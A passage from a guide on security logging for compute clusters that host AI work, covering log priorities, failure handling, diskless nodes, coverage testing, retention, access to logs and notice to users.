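CISA also wants agencies to log the prompts, outputs and actions of AI systems, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Barmettler works for a company that sells help with these rules.

A site that can't do everything at once could adopt the records in this order:

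1. Synchronise the clocks, give each person and each AI agent a separate account, and send logs to a central store. This costs little, and the later steps depend on it.
2. Turn on the records that installed software can already produce: Slurm accounting and script storage, the SFTP log and the Kubernetes API audit log. They mostly need configuration, and their volume is modest.
3. Collect flow records inside the cluster's outbound gateway and log connections from the login nodes. A large transfer will appear there whichever program sent it.
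4. Log file opens in the weights directory, if the site has one.
5. Log program starts, first on login nodes and then on compute nodes. This could add 10 GB a day and needs a performance test.
6. Record ordinary users' terminals. Program starts already cover many of their commands, and recordings contain the most private text.

A site that collects logs also needs someone to read the alerts. Shrader (2024), in *Managing HPC Security at LANL using Splunk and Nessus*, describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory combines system, Slurm and firewall logs in one store. Operators who already watch the clusters around the clock also watch a security panel, which shows events such as repeated failed logins and is empty most of the time. A smaller site could do the same with its existing staff.

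### What happens when logging fails

NIST's control for logging failures, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert named staff within a set time and take further actions of its choosing. These choices include whether users may continue to work.

Teleport's synchronous mode ends the session, while its asynchronous mode saves the events locally for later. NERSC's instrumented SSH server let users continue but lost the data.

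| Response to a failure | User's session | Job started with sbatch | Recording on a node without a disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | Ends | Continues | Needs no local storage |
| Continue and lose data | Continues | Continues | Leaves nothing to recover |
| Continue and save locally | Continues | Continues | Lost if the node restarts before the upload |

A long training job normally survives all three because sbatch has already handed it to the scheduler, but a job started from a terminal with srun or salloc may not. If such a job used 1,000 GPUs and saved a checkpoint every hour, a sudden end would lose about 500 GPU-hours of work on average, and the user would have to queue again.

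Guo and colleagues recommend that sites never automatically end a session with a running job in the computing zone, which is a reason not to use Teleport's synchronous mode there. For login nodes, they suggest tmux or GNU Screen, which keep a user's work running after the connection ends. However, a recorder tied to the SSH session misses whatever the job prints before the user reconnects.

An administrator can set the Linux audit system to crash the machine when it can't log an event. Some high-security servers use this setting, but on a compute node one full audit queue could stop a job running on 1,000 machines.

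A better response for compute nodes is to let the current job finish and start no new ones. Slurm can run a site's own health check on each node at regular intervals. If the check detects that logging has stopped, it can put the node into the draining state, which has this effect. For interactive sessions on the few machines that hold valuable weights, ending the session is reasonable because losing a record there is worse than interrupting a user.

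#### Nodes without disks

Many clusters have diskless compute nodes, which load their operating system over the network and run it from memory. The draft warns that these nodes have no local storage to hold logs during an outage of the central log service, so staff must respond quickly.

How quickly a node's memory buffer fills depends on the load. If 500 nodes together log 10 GB of program starts a day, each produces about 20 MB, and a 1 GB buffer would last 50 days on average. But a faulty script that started 1,000 programs a second would fill the buffer in 17 minutes at 1 KB per event. A restart would also erase the buffer. A relay server on the cluster's internal network can store many such nodes' logs on disk until the central service returns.

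### How to test the coverage

A coverage test performs one harmless, authorised action on each path and then looks for the record. It can find faults that a review of the configuration would miss, such as a log that never leaves the machine. The tester should use an ordinary account, because audit rules often treat root differently, and tell the security staff beforehand. The test has five steps:

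1. Write down which record each action should create, which person it should name and how soon it should arrive.
2. Give each action a unique label, such as a file name that starts with "covtest".
3. Perform the actions and note the exact times.
4. Search for the records in the central store. A log on the machine itself doesn't count, because an intruder could delete it.
5. Mark an action as passed only if the record arrived in time, named the right person and contained the expected details.

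The time limit should depend on the purpose of the record. An alert meant to stop a five-minute copy of a model's weights has to arrive within about a minute. Evidence for a later investigation can arrive later. Asynchronous recordings arrive only after the user logs out, and after an outage Teleport can take up to about 35 minutes to complete an abandoned upload.

These are invented results for a test with a limit of five minutes:

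| Path | Action | Expected record | Right person | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal session | Type "echo covtest-1" and log out | Terminal recording | Yes | 40 s | Pass |
| Single command | Run "touch /tmp/covtest-2" over SSH | login1 kernel log | Yes | 8 s | Pass |
| Script | Run a script that creates covtest-3 with touch | login1 kernel log | Yes | 8 s | Pass |
| Slurm job | Create covtest-4 with touch in a job on gpu203 | gpu203 kernel log | – | No record | Fail |
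| Kubernetes job | Create a Job named covtest-5 | API audit log | Yes | 3 s | Pass |
| File transfer | Download a 1 MB file named covtest-6 | SFTP log | Yes | 5 s | Pass |
| Port forwarding | Open a test page through login1 | login1 connection log | Yes | 12 s | Pass |
| File read | Open a dummy file in the weights directory | File-system audit log | Yes | 95 s | Pass |

The tester traces the missing record from its source. Slurm's database shows that the job ran on gpu203 and ended normally. A search on gpu203 finds a record of the program starting under the correct user ID, so the kernel logged it. But the node's log-forwarding program has been failing for weeks to connect to a log server that the site retired in October.

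gpu203 has no disk, and it starts from an old system image that still contains the retired server's address. Another 40 nodes use the same image. Their only logs are in memory, so the tester should copy them before anyone restarts the nodes. An administrator can then correct the image, and the tester can repeat the test on all 41.

On a cluster of 500 nodes, a test on one random node would have had an 8% chance of finding this fault. Testing 20 random nodes would have raised the chance to about 82%. Because the job takes only a second or so, a site can run it on every node.

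CISA's checklists also cover whether an agency can detect a decline in its logging, according to Help Net Security. A site can detect a decline by having every node run a small labelled program every ten minutes and raising an alert when two entries in a row are missing. On 500 nodes, this adds 72,000 log entries, or about 72 MB, a day. A site should still repeat the full test after each upgrade of the SSH server, Slurm, Kubernetes or the node images.

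### How long to keep the records

M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately, but retrievable logs may first need a step such as restoring an archive. Barmettler points out that the six-month minimum still applies even though the memorandum's "Advanced" maturity level requires only three searchable months.

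The minimum set is small enough to keep for these periods. At 12 GB a day, its logs take up about 2.2 TB over six months and 4.4 TB over a full year. Logging every file open for a year would take up about 91 TB.

Under a policy approved in 2008, NCSA generally discards its most detailed logs after about four weeks. These are SSH logs that contain most command-line input and output as well as file transfers. If NCSA finds suspicious activity, it can save the relevant parts with the incident records. It may keep network flows, login records, process accounting and system logs for longer.

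Separating content from metadata in this way is sensible because terminal text contains the most private information and quickly becomes less useful if nobody suspects a problem. But four weeks is too short where a theft could go unnoticed for months. A site with valuable model weights could keep recordings for three to six months and the records that link people to jobs for at least a year. Slurm's purge settings have to preserve job records for that long.

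Recordings can also outlast the index needed to find them. Teleport's web page uses the audit log to find recordings, but Teleport stores the two separately. If a site deletes audit entries after six months, older recordings will presumably disappear from the page even though the files still exist.

### Access to the logs and secrets in them

The central store contains a detailed account of everyone's work, and an intruder who could edit it could hide a theft. Cluster administrators shouldn't be able to change or delete its contents, because the logs record their work too. M-26-14's Advanced level requires encryption, as well as regular hashing, which can reveal changes. Its top level adds temporary access, granted only when needed, and two approvals before anyone disposes of old logs. CISA also describes a separate evidence store that nobody can alter.

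Most staff need only part of the data. User support staff need job scripts and exit codes, and network engineers need flow records. Only a few investigators should be able to read terminal recordings, and the store should log each time they do.

Even careful logging will capture some of the passwords and access keys that users type. Automatic filters can recognise keys with a fixed format but will miss many ordinary passwords. A tester can check the filter by including a fake key in the coverage test. A site can let most staff search a filtered copy and keep the original under tighter control. Anyone who finds a working password in a log should have its owner change it, since deleting the entry doesn't help if somebody has already read it.

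Teleport can send recordings to a language model and save its summaries. If an outside company runs the model, that company also receives any password shown on screen. CISA treats AI output as derived data and wants agencies to preserve its connection to the original record, so an investigator should check a summary against the recording before relying on it.

### Notice to users

NCSA's policy allows staff to modify secure channels such as SSH to monitor them. NCSA promises to notify users through agreements, login banners or other means. It also promises to tell them as soon as possible if it detects inappropriate activity involving their accounts.

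A login banner alone doesn't cover many of the access paths that a terminal recorder misses. Someone who submits jobs through a web portal, the Slurm REST interface or kubectl never sees the SSH banner, and nobody reads it when a script logs in every night. The site should therefore put its monitoring notice in the agreement that each user accepts before receiving an account, with a reminder on the portal's login page. The notice should list the kinds of data the site collects, such as job scripts and file names, how long it keeps them and who can read them. Some countries require employers to consult staff representatives before monitoring employees, so a site with users abroad should take legal advice before recording.
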